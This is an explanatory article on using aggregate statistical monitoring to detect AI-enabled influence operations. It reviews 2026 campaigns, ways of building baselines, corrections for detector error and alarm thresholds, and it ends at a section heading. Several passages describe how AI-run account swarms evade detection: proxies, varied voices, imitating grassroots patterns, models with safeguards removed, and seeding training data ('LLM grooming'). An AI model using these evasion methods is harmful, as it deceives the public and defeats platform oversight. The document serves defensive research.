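# Population-level monitoring for early detection of AI-enabled manipulation

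## What population-level monitoring is, and how campaigns are found without it

Population-level monitoring means tracking aggregate measures of a whole population or platform to detect unusual changes, without starting from a suspect. Almost any regularly counted measure can be used, such as posts per day on a topic, the share of commenting accounts less than a month old, answers to a weekly opinion poll, or the number of disputed card payments. Analysts estimate a baseline, the expected range of a measure when no manipulation is taking place, and raise an alarm when the measure leaves that range. Epidemiologists and fraud departments have long used this method. A newer proposal is to use it for early detection of AI-enabled manipulation, which is the covert or deceptive use of AI systems to change what many people believe or do. Nobody has publicly described a complete system of this kind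 in operation, though several of its parts exist.

Most of what the public knows about AI-enabled manipulation concerns influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway a population while hiding who is behind them. The companies that look for these operations use similar definitions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes deceptive attempts to shape opinion or political outcomes by people who conceal their identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that operators may also hide an activity's sponsorship or the coordination behind it. Influence operations are older than AI and can be run without it, for example by a room of people typing under false names. AI-enabled manipulation also includes activity that is not an influence operation, such as a fraud ring using chatbots to persuade strangers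 to hand over gift cards, without trying to shape their opinions.

The form that most worries many researchers is the AI swarm, a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and adapt to responses with little human oversight. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal Science published in January 2026, give the definition five parts. The agents in a malicious swarm:

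- keep persistent identities and memory;
- coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to what humans reply;
- operate with minimal human oversight;
- can work across several platforms.

Older campaigns repeated a message to make it visible, using manually set schedules and fixed scripts, so their accounts closely resembled one another. Software that checks for coordination looks for this resemblance. Accounts that keep a record of their own histories, write in different voices and post at irregular hours resemble one another much less, which makes them harder for the software to detect.

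An example from Anthropic's report shows why aggregates are useful. Suppose an operator creates a hundred accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of one country, and uses them all to promote the same political view for a week. A moderator who judges single posts finds opinions, perhaps with nothing false in them. A bot detector, which classifies accounts one at a time from features such as age and posting rhythm, may find a hundred plausible people if the operator has been careful. An investigator could uncover the whole network from one mistake, such as a shared server, but someone has to flag an account first. An analyst doing population-level monitoring checks whether the view is appearing more often, from more new accounts, or in tighter bursts than in an ordinary week in that country. If it is, the analyst knows where to investigate, but not yet which accounts are fake, or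 whether any are.

Schroeder and colleagues propose something close to this as a first line of defence, with publicly audited detectors that continuously scan live traffic for statistically anomalous coordination. The detectors would examine behaviour and provenance rather than the meaning of posts, so that nobody has to decide what is true. They also propose watching for narratives that gradually become aligned, and creating an "AI Influence Observatory" where researchers and institutions would pool evidence.

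The closest working model is syndromic surveillance in public health, in which a health department counts symptoms before patients are diagnosed. Hospitals report how many emergency patients arrived with fever and cough. Pharmacies may add sales of cold remedies, and schools may add absences. Software compares each count with the normal level for that time of year. If a count is unusually high, an epidemiologist calls the hospitals and asks for laboratory tests to find out whether the cause is influenza, something new, or wildfire smoke. The counts can't identify the germ, but they allow testing to start some days earlier.

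Like disease surveillance, population-level monitoring starts with a quick count and leaves the slower diagnosis for afterwards. The two differ in two ways. First, people who run influence operations study how platforms catch them, which a virus cannot do, and Schroeder and colleagues expect them to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. Second, a doctor can confirm influenza with a laboratory test whose error rate is known, but confirming an influence operation depends on an investigator's judgement about who controlled the accounts and why.

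### Four hard cases

Whether something is AI-enabled manipulation depends on deception and purpose, and an aggregate measure contains neither.

Suppose a political party announces that it will use AI to write its posts, and then publishes ten times as many. This is not manipulation, because readers know who is speaking and that AI is writing the posts. Schroeder and colleagues think that disclosed tools without impersonation might widen participation by helping people who lack the time or fluency to write. The number of posts favouring the party would still jump, and if analysts raised an alarm about it, that would be a false alarm in the strict sense that no manipulation is taking place. It would be manipulation if the party sent the same text through accounts that pose as unaffiliated voters. It would also be manipulation if the party openly used its AI to fabricate a recording of a rival,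 because the definition covers deceptive uses as well as covert ones. The daily count of posts could be the same in all three cases.

Suppose a few thousand tenants agree in private chat groups to post about rents at eight o'clock on Thursday, and share some suggested wording. An outside observer would see a burst of near-identical posts from accounts that had never mentioned rent before, but everyone involved is who they claim to be. This is not an influence operation under the definition used here, because the tenants are not hiding who is behind the effort. The case is slightly less clear under Anthropic's definition, which lists concealed coordination, because the tenants did not advertise their chat groups. That definition also requires an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence. Reading the clause on concealed coordination strictly would make much of ordinary politics suspect,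 so it seems better to base the test on identity and sponsorship. Schroeder and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell malicious AI coordination from genuine mobilisation, partly because real movements also produce bursts of activity.

A content farm that wants only advertising money is a borderline case. It deceives readers by publishing AI-written stories under invented bylines, but it doesn't care what they come to believe. The sensible reading is that manipulation requires deception aimed at beliefs or conduct beyond the page view, which excludes the farm even though a click is literally conduct. Such a farm may later turn to manipulation, however. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated engagement bait to find targets for gift-card fraud, which is manipulation on any reading. Anthropic traced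 about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, whose sites took whichever political side the paying customer preferred. An analyst counting pages built from one template would see much the same thing in each case.

The last case has no operator. A very large number of people ask one popular chatbot about tax policy, and its answers lean slightly in one direction because of some accident of training. Nobody is using the chatbot covertly, so this is not manipulation. Yet of the four cases it might move opinion polls the most, and investigators who look for fake accounts would not find it. An alarm would therefore be very useful, even though it would count as a false positive. Schroeder and colleagues describe a complication they call "LLM grooming", in which operators flood the web with text meant for the crawlers that collect training data. They point to the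 pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which has articles duplicated across hundreds of domains and few human readers, as a sign that this is already happening. A chatbot that leans because of grooming is a channel for somebody's manipulation even though its maker intends none, and the polls would look the same as if the lean were accidental.

An alarm from population-level monitoring shows only that something has changed. Someone then has to gather facts to decide whether to call the cause manipulation.

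### The argument for monitoring

The case for building such a system is an argument with four premises.

1. Manipulation large enough to matter leaves a trace in aggregate measures.
2. Analysts can tell that trace from ordinary change.
3. They can do so soon enough for a response to help.
4. The costs in data, privacy and false alarms are acceptable.

If all of these hold, population-level monitoring will catch campaigns that would otherwise be missed or found too late, and its benefits will outweigh its harms. But any one of them could fail. A campaign might decide a close election by swaying a few thousand voters in two counties, too few for any national measure to detect. A trace might be real but no bigger than the swing in opinion after a televised debate. An alarm might be correct but come the day after the vote. Or the system might work only if somebody stores everyone's messages.

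Whether a campaign is "large enough to matter" also depends on whether size is measured by audience or by harm. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that drive a single journalist or politician out of public life with tailored abuse. Such a campaign could matter a great deal without shifting any population average.

If investigations that start from leads already find the important campaigns quickly, monitoring adds little even when every premise of the argument is true. The campaigns that came to light in 2026 are the natural place to check this.

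### How the campaigns of 2026 came to light

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run influence campaigns with AI agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. According to the Times article, as republished by The Indian Express, the operators built the agents on freely downloadable Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards switched off, and nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the campaigns were relatively crude, and that officials and researchers counted them among the first known cases in which agents built on such models handled nearly the whole process.

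The primary document for the Iranian campaign is almost certainly Meta's report, which came out three weeks earlier. It lists 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities and ran political meme pages. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The follower count, targets and tactics all match the newspaper's account, but the two differ on the role of AI agents, which is what made the campaign news. Meta writes that the operators used AI for some of their content, and says elsewhere in the report that it has not yet seen threat actors deploy agentic systems extensively at scale. Either the officials who spoke to the newspaper knew more about how the accounts were run, or "agent-run" overstates what the agents did.

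Meta says it found the campaign through an internal investigation but does not explain what prompted it. The company rated the campaign's reach as "moderate", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), and none of the politicians or news outlets that the operators approached agreed to collaborate. It is hard to think of an aggregate measure that would have revealed the campaign sooner. Thirty-five accounts posting anti-Republican memes are too few to stand out among American political posts. The operators routed all their traffic through proxies in the United States and Canada, so a count of posts by country of origin would not have revealed them either. Their audience did grow, but popular new meme accounts are common. Neither The Indian Express nor Anews gives the number of accounts or followers in the Chinese campaign, so it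 is not possible to assess whether an aggregate measure would have detected that one.

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. They joined arguments about Israel's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. According to Ynet, co-founder Maor Sellek conceded that the company should have told the platforms about the exercise. The Jerusalem Post reported that he called it defensive research and said the agents had little success in boosting engagement. A Meta spokesperson told the newspaper that it was probably a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and that automated detection had removed most of them.

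That makes IntelEye the clearest case here of software catching a network in bulk, although Meta did not say whether its system works from aggregates or, as seems more likely, from the behaviour of individual accounts. A measure of average opinion would probably have missed the campaign, since the comments pushed in both directions. A measure of volume might have caught it, because a thousand busy commenters add noticeably to the debate in one small country. It is impossible to tell from press reports how early it would have done so, because they date the campaign differently. Ynet reports that American intelligence and the platforms noticed the activity at the start of the year, while The Indian Express places the campaign in the summer.

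Ynet also links IntelEye to an unnamed Israeli operation in Meta's report, but the link is doubtful. The operation had 1,263 accounts and Pages and about 248,000 Instagram followers, and Meta thinks a for-hire firm ran it for several clients. Its audiences were in France, Britain, Australia, Iran, the United States and three African countries, and Meta does not list Israel among them. Meta found the operation while investigating suspected inauthentic behaviour in the region.

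Every influence network in Meta's report used generative AI in some form, and the company still found them through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Meta also tracks the daily activity of Doppelganger, a Russian operation it has reported on since 2022 and whose advertisements its automated systems usually block before anyone sees them. That activity stopped in late January 2026, stayed at zero for more than a month, and resumed in March, targeting Hungary ahead of an election. Meta could track these changes because it already knew how to recognise Doppelganger, and detecting a new operation is harder.

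Unlike platforms, AI companies see the prompts, often before anything is published. One person in Kenya used Anthropic's model Claude to write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, under two dedicated hashtags. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic found the account after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Anthropic then rated the operation Category One, the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond where it began. A count of Kenyan hashtags might well have picked up those batches, since a new hashtag starts from zero. It would also have picked up the same person's advertising, because they used an identical template to promote retail brands. The campaign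 reached no real audience, so missing it would have mattered very little.

Anthropic's report covers nine influence operations. Two were found through outside tips, two through what the company calls internal detections, and five through investigations by its own staff. One of the tips came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. It exposed a Russian-run production line for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, the highest rating among the operations it scored. Much of the station's audience listened on FM radio, where a monitor built on social media data would have detected little.

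Of the cases in the report, LKM Company's network is the best candidate for earlier discovery through aggregate data. The agency registered the domains of its 70 sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. Most of the 250 or more accounts that commented on the articles dated from June and July of that year. On 11 September the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. All of this could be counted from public data. But 70 domains are a tiny share of all those registered in ten weeks, so the count would have had to group them by shared hosting or shared text, which starts to resemble an investigation. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but here too, most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

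Companies also share leads with each other. OpenAI began with some AI-generated social media posts and followed them to the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank with a national sovereignty index favorable to Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. Meta removed 24 related accounts and Pages after reviewing information from OpenAI. The Pages had about 200 followers, and the Instagram profiles had about as many. The institute had registered its website in February 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's report. A campaign this small would not noticeably change aggregate data, but a person could find it by reading odd posts.

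Storm-1516 is researchers' name for a Russian operation that stages fake videos and launders them through influencers. An NPR story, KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), gives a timetable for one attack in the weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November. On a Tuesday in October, a month-old account with few followers posted two fraudulent videos about a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University flagged as bots shared the post immediately. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One video collected roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to the threat intelligence company Alethea. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had taken their posts down.

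Linvill and several other research groups made the attribution quickly because they recognized the operation's methods: actors with swapped faces, and amplifiers who had pushed its stories before. Monitoring aggregates would have been slower. For the first twelve hours the only trace was fifteen shares, too few for any platform-wide count to single out. Views then climbed steeply, as they do whenever large accounts pick up a story, so any alarm would have gone off when the audience was already watching.

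Another Russian operation of the same weeks, Matryoshka, would have been easy to catch by comparing views with reposts. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* relays figures from Bloomberg and the research group Antibot4Navalny. One clip, with a false accusation against Senator Amy Klobuchar, had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. Another gained 50,839 views in 20 minutes and a single repost. Views could climb to 200,000 within an hour and then suddenly stop. Software that tracked views per repost across X could flag such posts almost at once. But the ratio is abnormal because most of the viewers are probably not people, so the software would be detecting a fake audience.

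On 14 October X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected operations linked to Iran, Russia and China. Its statement, reproduced in Enikos.gr's *Το X ανέστειλε περισσότερους από 13.000 λογαριασμούς σε επιχειρήσεις ξένης επιρροής* (2026), credited "proactive sweeps and investigations". A sweep of the whole platform might be quite close to population-level monitoring. But X published no evidence and no breakdown by country, according to VOA's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran*, so outsiders cannot tell what the sweeps measured or how long the accounts had been active. A jump of 13,000 would not stand out in the company's own totals either. X told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024, about 60,000 times as many, according to Večernji list's *X u godinu dana suspendirao 800 milijuna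 računa zbog manipulacija*.

Large account counts can also mislead in the other direction. Earlier in the year, X had announced a Chinese network of 200,000 accounts, and about 200 of them were posting against AI data centres, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. Their cartoons matched ones in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, so a public lead existed before X's announcement. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta argues that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. She recalls from her own work on such networks that an ominous number sometimes described accounts that had spent months "yelling into the void".

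These cases are a weaker test of monitoring because somebody found all of them. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, buys fake engagement and records how much of it the platforms remove. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the Russian network VKontakte left most of it in place. In a trial with advertisements, €252 bought the researchers 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 fake comments. The known campaigns are therefore probably unrepresentative, with too many operators who made mistakes that investigators could use. Aggregates would not have exposed the Iranian meme pages any sooner, but that is weak evidence about the undiscovered campaigns that a monitor is meant to find. Advocates of monitoring can't count those campaigns in their favour either, since no one knows how many there are or whether they reach anybody.

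The closest thing to a population survey in 2026 came from Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) summarises the New York Times's account of the study. Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six midterm races in five states, from 168,000 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, between 31 August and 19 October. It classified about 19,300 of the accounts, or 11.5 per cent, as fake or coordinated. About one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, and in the race for governor of Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the candidates' posts.

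Yet real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of all views on X. If that figure refers to whose posts people saw, the average fake post drew roughly a sixtieth of the views of a real one. This estimate is rough because the one-in-nine figure covers four platforms, while the share of views covers only X. Cyabra has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, so it deserves some credit for publishing the share of views, which is not alarming. It has not established where the networks came from or whether they changed any votes.

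The study began with a topic instead of a suspect, as population-level monitoring should. It flagged one in nine posts, but raising an alarm would require knowing whether that share is unusually high. UA.News doesn't report a baseline for comparison, such as the share of posts the same method flags around a Senate race in a quiet month or would have flagged in 2022.

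## Baselines: measuring what is normal while AI text spreads

The account of Cyabra's study gives no baseline, and an average alone would not be enough. Suppose an analyst tracks daily posts about electricity prices in one country. The baseline starts with a level, say 400 posts a day, and a trend, because the platform is growing. It needs weekly and seasonal cycles, since people post less on Sundays and more in winter, when the bills arrive. It has to allow for known upcoming events, such as a price rise on 1 March. It also has to account for the make-up of the sample, because the count could double if the platform began to supply posts from a second app. The analyst needs all of this to judge whether 900 posts on a Tuesday is surprising.

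A baseline that ignores existing trends can easily make an ordinary decline look like an effect of AI. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, asked whether people stopped seeking advice from strangers after ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. They compared monthly post counts in 26 advice communities and 90 hobby communities, using the same six calendar months before and after the release to cancel out seasonal swings. Advice-seeking had not fallen. Posts in six communities built around low-stakes curiosity did fall by 18.3 per cent relative to the hobby groups (p = 0.002), but when the researchers ran the same comparison at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed, they found that these communities had already been shrinking by roughly 18 per cent a year. Any monitoring system could use placebo dates like these to measure how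 large an "effect" its method produces when nothing has happened.

Researchers have measured the share of text written by AI more than anything else a monitor might track. The text is often public, and AI-run accounts have to produce a lot of it. Text from before 2022 also provides a natural baseline, because almost nobody published AI text before then. Opinion polls have no comparable baseline period, and AI can now fill in the answers too.

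### Correcting for detector errors

Researchers usually estimate this share by running a detector, software that classifies texts as human or AI, over a large sample. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts it leaves unflagged. The flagged share therefore mixes correct flags with mistaken ones:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

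Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 12 per cent of posts. The true share of AI-written posts is then 0.09 / 0.87, or 10.3 per cent. If the specificity is really 0.95, the true share is 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2 per cent.

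The same error can look like a change over time. Suppose the true share stays at 10.3 per cent while the specificity slips from 0.97 to 0.95, perhaps because people have picked up phrases from chatbots. The flagged share rises from 12 to 13.8 per cent. An analyst who still assumes 0.97 will report that AI text has grown from 10.3 to 12.4 per cent of posts, although the true share has not changed.

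A detector's errors do less harm when its error rates are constant. Each extra percentage point of AI text then raises the flagged share by sensitivity + specificity − 1, whatever the starting level. In the example, that is 0.87 of a percentage point. An analyst who only needs to detect changes can therefore manage with a mediocre detector with stable error rates.

### How much of the web contains AI text

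In 2026, two teams measured how much of the web is written with AI, using the same archive and the same main detector, and got very different answers. The archive is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's regular snapshots of the public web, and the detector is Open Pangram, which anyone can download. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. They found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of the pages from July 2026, and on 35 per cent of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center, which ran the study, says in its methodology that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date. The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, which the researchers treat as probable mistakes but do not correct for.

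Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, did make the correction. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of text. They measured specificity on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, assuming that nearly every flag on these pages is a mistake. To check this assumption, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the pages, and it flagged two.

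The team had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1 per cent of human texts in a standard test collection. On real pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. An analyst who relied on the test collection would have used a specificity of 0.99 in the formula and overestimated the amount of AI text, by a large margin for bilingual pages.

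Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a labelled collection of AI pages from the open web. The team instead used test collections, in which Open Pangram detected about 73 per cent of fully AI-written English texts but only 36 per cent of those in other languages.

Visokay and colleagues then combined these numbers in a hierarchical model. They sorted pages into cells by language, length, type of domain and how central the site is in the web's network of links. The model estimates the AI share in each cell and corrects it for detector errors, which can also differ between kinds of page. For cells with few pages, it draws on data from cells that share some of their characteristics, so a handful of odd pages can't produce an extreme estimate. Finally, the team weighted each cell by its number of pages in the whole archive, because they had deliberately oversampled the most central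 sites, which are rare.

An estimated 23.6 per cent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
| --- | --- |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
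| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The two least central of six tiers, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, account for about four-fifths of the growth since the end of 2021. The differences between groups only partly explain one another. For example, the gap between .com and .gov narrows from 23.6 to 18.9 points when the model gives both the same mix of languages, lengths and centrality.

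The interval around the headline figure is narrower than the real uncertainty. The main model allows the detectors' error rates to change once after 2021 and then holds them fixed. Alternative versions that also do this, but let the AI share vary over time, give estimates between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent. But when the team let specificity drift gradually in a small pilot, the final estimate fell to between 9 and 22 per cent, depending on how much drift they allowed. Both kinds of model fitted the pilot data about equally well. No new web text is certain to be human-written, so a rising flag rate could mean more AI text or a less accurate detector, and researchers have to rely on assumptions to separate the two. A second detector, Binoculars, could in principle have helped, but in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

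The gap between the two studies is also larger than it first seems, because Pew's 10 per cent is for English pages and is best compared with the 32.8 per cent for English-only pages. Some of the gap comes from the corrections, and some from the exclusion of pages with little text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages without that exclusion. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but 10 per cent is below the range. Both teams clearly find a steep rise, but a baseline from one study can't be used to judge a measurement made with the other's methods.

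### Social media

Neither study provides much evidence about social media, where most of the monitoring would take place. Common Crawl can't access many of the large platforms, and individual posts are often too short for a detector to classify reliably.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) is the most detailed public study of a platform, covering 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. La Cava and colleagues ran a detector on comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted only those it rated at least 99 per cent likely to be AI-written. The monthly share peaked at 6.33 per cent in r/askscience and 8.46 per cent in r/teenagers, but never exceeded 1.28 per cent in r/politics. Lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 per cent doubles the overall estimate. The detector also flagged comments posted in r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed, which they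 describe as repetitive and lacking punctuation, and attribute to primitive text generators. The detector looks for statistically predictable text, so it more likely misclassified teenagers' repetitive comments as AI-written, which would mean that part of the community's high score comes from false positives.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared average detector scores rather than labelling individual texts. They measured how the averages changed from before ChatGPT to 2024 and 2025, and compared the change in advice communities with the change in hobby communities, so that any constant bias cancelled out. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities, but comments showed no such difference. The method also cancels out any rise common to both groups, so it would miss a campaign that spread AI text evenly across Reddit.

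The newest estimate, from July 2026, is much higher. It comes from a browser extension that scans posts as people scroll, made by Pangram, the company behind the detector. According to PPC Land, the extension's first report covers 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words on five platforms, from users who agreed to share their data. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that as much as 41 per cent of the longer posts these users saw on LinkedIn were probably AI-generated, as were about a third on X and a tenth on Reddit. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that 98 per cent of Reddit replies were human-written, which fits the low figures in the older study.

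People who install an AI detector in their browser are unlikely to be typical users, and the overall figure of one in four posts of more than 250 words depends on which platforms they visit. If the share were 41 per cent on LinkedIn and 17 per cent elsewhere, and a third of the posts came from LinkedIn, the total would be 25 per cent. If more LinkedIn users then installed the extension and supplied half the posts, the total would rise to 29 per cent even though the share on each platform stayed the same.

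### Counting words instead of classifying texts

Researchers can also measure AI text without a detector. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. They calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in each year, using 14.4 million biomedical abstracts. They then drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022, extended it to 2024, and compared the expected share q with the observed share p. The difference p − q measures the extra share of abstracts that use a word, and the ratio p / q identifies rare words that have suddenly become popular. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that AI had processed at least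 4.5 per cent of that year's abstracts.

That figure is a minimum, because AI can write an abstract without using the word. Looking for any of several marker words raises the minimum. It was 11.1 per cent with a group of 222 rarer words and 11.0 per cent with a separate group of ten common words. Using the same method, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that AI influenced 15.3 per cent of engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9 per cent in 2025.

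The type of word that surges helps to explain the cause. The words that surged during the pandemic were almost all content words, such as "respiratory", while those that surged in 2024 were mostly style words. This distinction helps to estimate how much people use AI, but it is less helpful for finding manipulation. Influence operations push names, slogans and accusations, which are content words, but news events also make content words more common. "Ebola" and "Zika" both appeared far more often than expected in the years of their outbreaks.

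Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied the method to Korean and tested it on years before ChatGPT. It falsely detected as much as 2.9 points of "AI text" in those years, so smaller results are not reliable evidence of AI use. An early version also produced a spurious thirty-fold excess for a year before ChatGPT because the make-up of the data had changed. For 2026, Lee estimates that AI processed at least 33.0 per cent of Korean abstracts. The minimum fell to 14.7 per cent when Lee counted only words that clearly reflected style rather than subject.

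Marker words also become less reliable over time. Lee cites earlier research showing that "delve" became less common once it was notorious, and that ChatGPT's favourite words had begun to turn up in podcasts and academic talks. If people start using these words themselves, the excess is no longer a safe minimum estimate of AI use. In Pew's data on pages published since ChatGPT's release, 27 typical AI words were about as common in early 2026 as in early 2024, but the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8 to 9.4 per cent over the same period. Someone relying on a fixed word list would have concluded that AI writing had levelled off.

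### Most AI text manipulates nobody

The obvious objection to using any of these measures as an alarm is that nearly all AI text is harmless, like a roofer's web page or a Korean scientist's abstract, and the amount is growing so quickly that a campaign would not be noticeable. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.59 billion pages with enough text to count, so even if it captured all 8,913 of LKM Company's known articles, they would add less than 0.0006 percentage points to the AI share. Ordinary growth of 8.1 points a year adds more than 250 times as much every week.

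The best response is to look at one topic or community at a time. Suppose a political forum receives 5,000 long comments a month and a detector normally flags 50 of them, or 1 per cent. An operator adds 300 AI-written comments and the detector catches 210. The flagged share rises to 4.9 per cent, which is easy to notice. Discussion forums suit this approach because their normal flagged share seems to be low, at least on Reddit.

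This reply works for some campaigns, but it has three weaknesses. The most serious is that many texts are too short for detectors. La Cava and colleagues' length requirement removed about three-quarters of their comments, and most of the Kenyan operator's tweets would probably have been too short even for Pangram's 50-word minimum. Detectors' error rates also vary between groups, so an influx of bilingual users might be mistaken for bots. Communities also take up AI at different times for innocent reasons. The peak in r/askscience came in July 2023, and nobody has suggested that a campaign caused it.

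An analyst could reduce the last problem by comparing the two sides of an argument. If people use AI because it is convenient, the share of AI text should rise among both supporters and opponents of a policy, so a rise on only one side is more suspicious. This comparison would still miss a two-sided campaign like IntelEye's, and it would wrongly flag a party that openly used AI to write its posts. The share of AI text is therefore more useful as background for other measures than as a warning sign. An analyst can use it to judge how much AI writing to expect in a suspicious cluster of posts, since a 30 per cent share means something different on LinkedIn than in r/politics.

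### Baselines that already contain manipulation

The other objection applies to every measure. If an operator was already writing 5 per cent of the posts on a topic when monitoring began, those posts are part of the baseline, and the campaign can continue at the same rate for years without raising an alarm. A baseline that analysts keep updating from recent data can also absorb a campaign that starts later and grows slowly. Analysts might notice only when the campaign pauses, as Doppelganger did, and only if the system also flags unexplained falls.

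Archived data from before 2022 solve part of this problem because they contain almost no AI text, which is why Visokay and colleagues could use them to measure specificity. But they still contain manipulation, since people ran influence operations by hand long before then. They also become less relevant with age. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Reddit communities drift further as the gap between two periods grows, so a forum's habits in 2021 are a poor guide to its habits in 2026. Analysts therefore have to choose between cleaner old data and more relevant recent data.

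Placebo dates don't fully solve the problem either. They worked for ChatGPT because it had a public release date and could not have affected anything earlier. With influence operations, an analyst can pick dates with no known campaign, but can't be sure there was none.

Comparing countries is probably the best way to detect a campaign with a single target. If AI-written posts about an election surge in one country but not in its neighbours, the general spread of AI is a weaker explanation. This works even when the baseline already includes some of the campaign's posts, provided that the campaign has grown since. However, AI use spreads at different times and rates across countries and languages. Lee found that typical AI vocabulary appeared in Korean abstracts about a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. On the web, AI text has recently grown by 10.8 points a year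 on English-only pages and by 4.8 points on pages without English. An analyst would need neighbours whose levels of AI text had closely tracked the target country's for some time, and would have to hope that the operator had not targeted them too. LKM Company published in about 20 languages, so its articles would have raised the measure in many of the comparison countries, and subtracting their figures from the target country's would have hidden part of the campaign's effect.

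## Deciding when a deviation is an alarm

Once analysts have a baseline, they need a rule for how far a measure must stray from it before they investigate. The simplest rule compares each new observation with a forecast. In the earlier example of daily posts about electricity prices, the baseline might forecast 520 posts for a Tuesday in January: 400 for the usual level, 90 more for winter and 30 more for the day of the week. If the actual count is 900, the residual is 380. The analyst divides this by the standard deviation of past forecast errors, say 120, to get a standardised residual z of 3.2, which raises an alarm if the threshold is z > 3.

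Dividing by the standard deviation puts series of very different sizes on one scale, so the same threshold can be used for posts, new accounts and card payments. If forecast errors are normally distributed, z exceeds 3 by chance on 0.135 per cent of days, or about once every two years.

Walter Shewhart devised this kind of rule for factories in the 1920s. It uses only the latest observation, so it can miss a small change for a long time, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) explains. A campaign that kept a series one standard deviation above its usual average would run for about six weeks, on average, before a daily value crossed the alarm threshold.

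### Adding up small deviations

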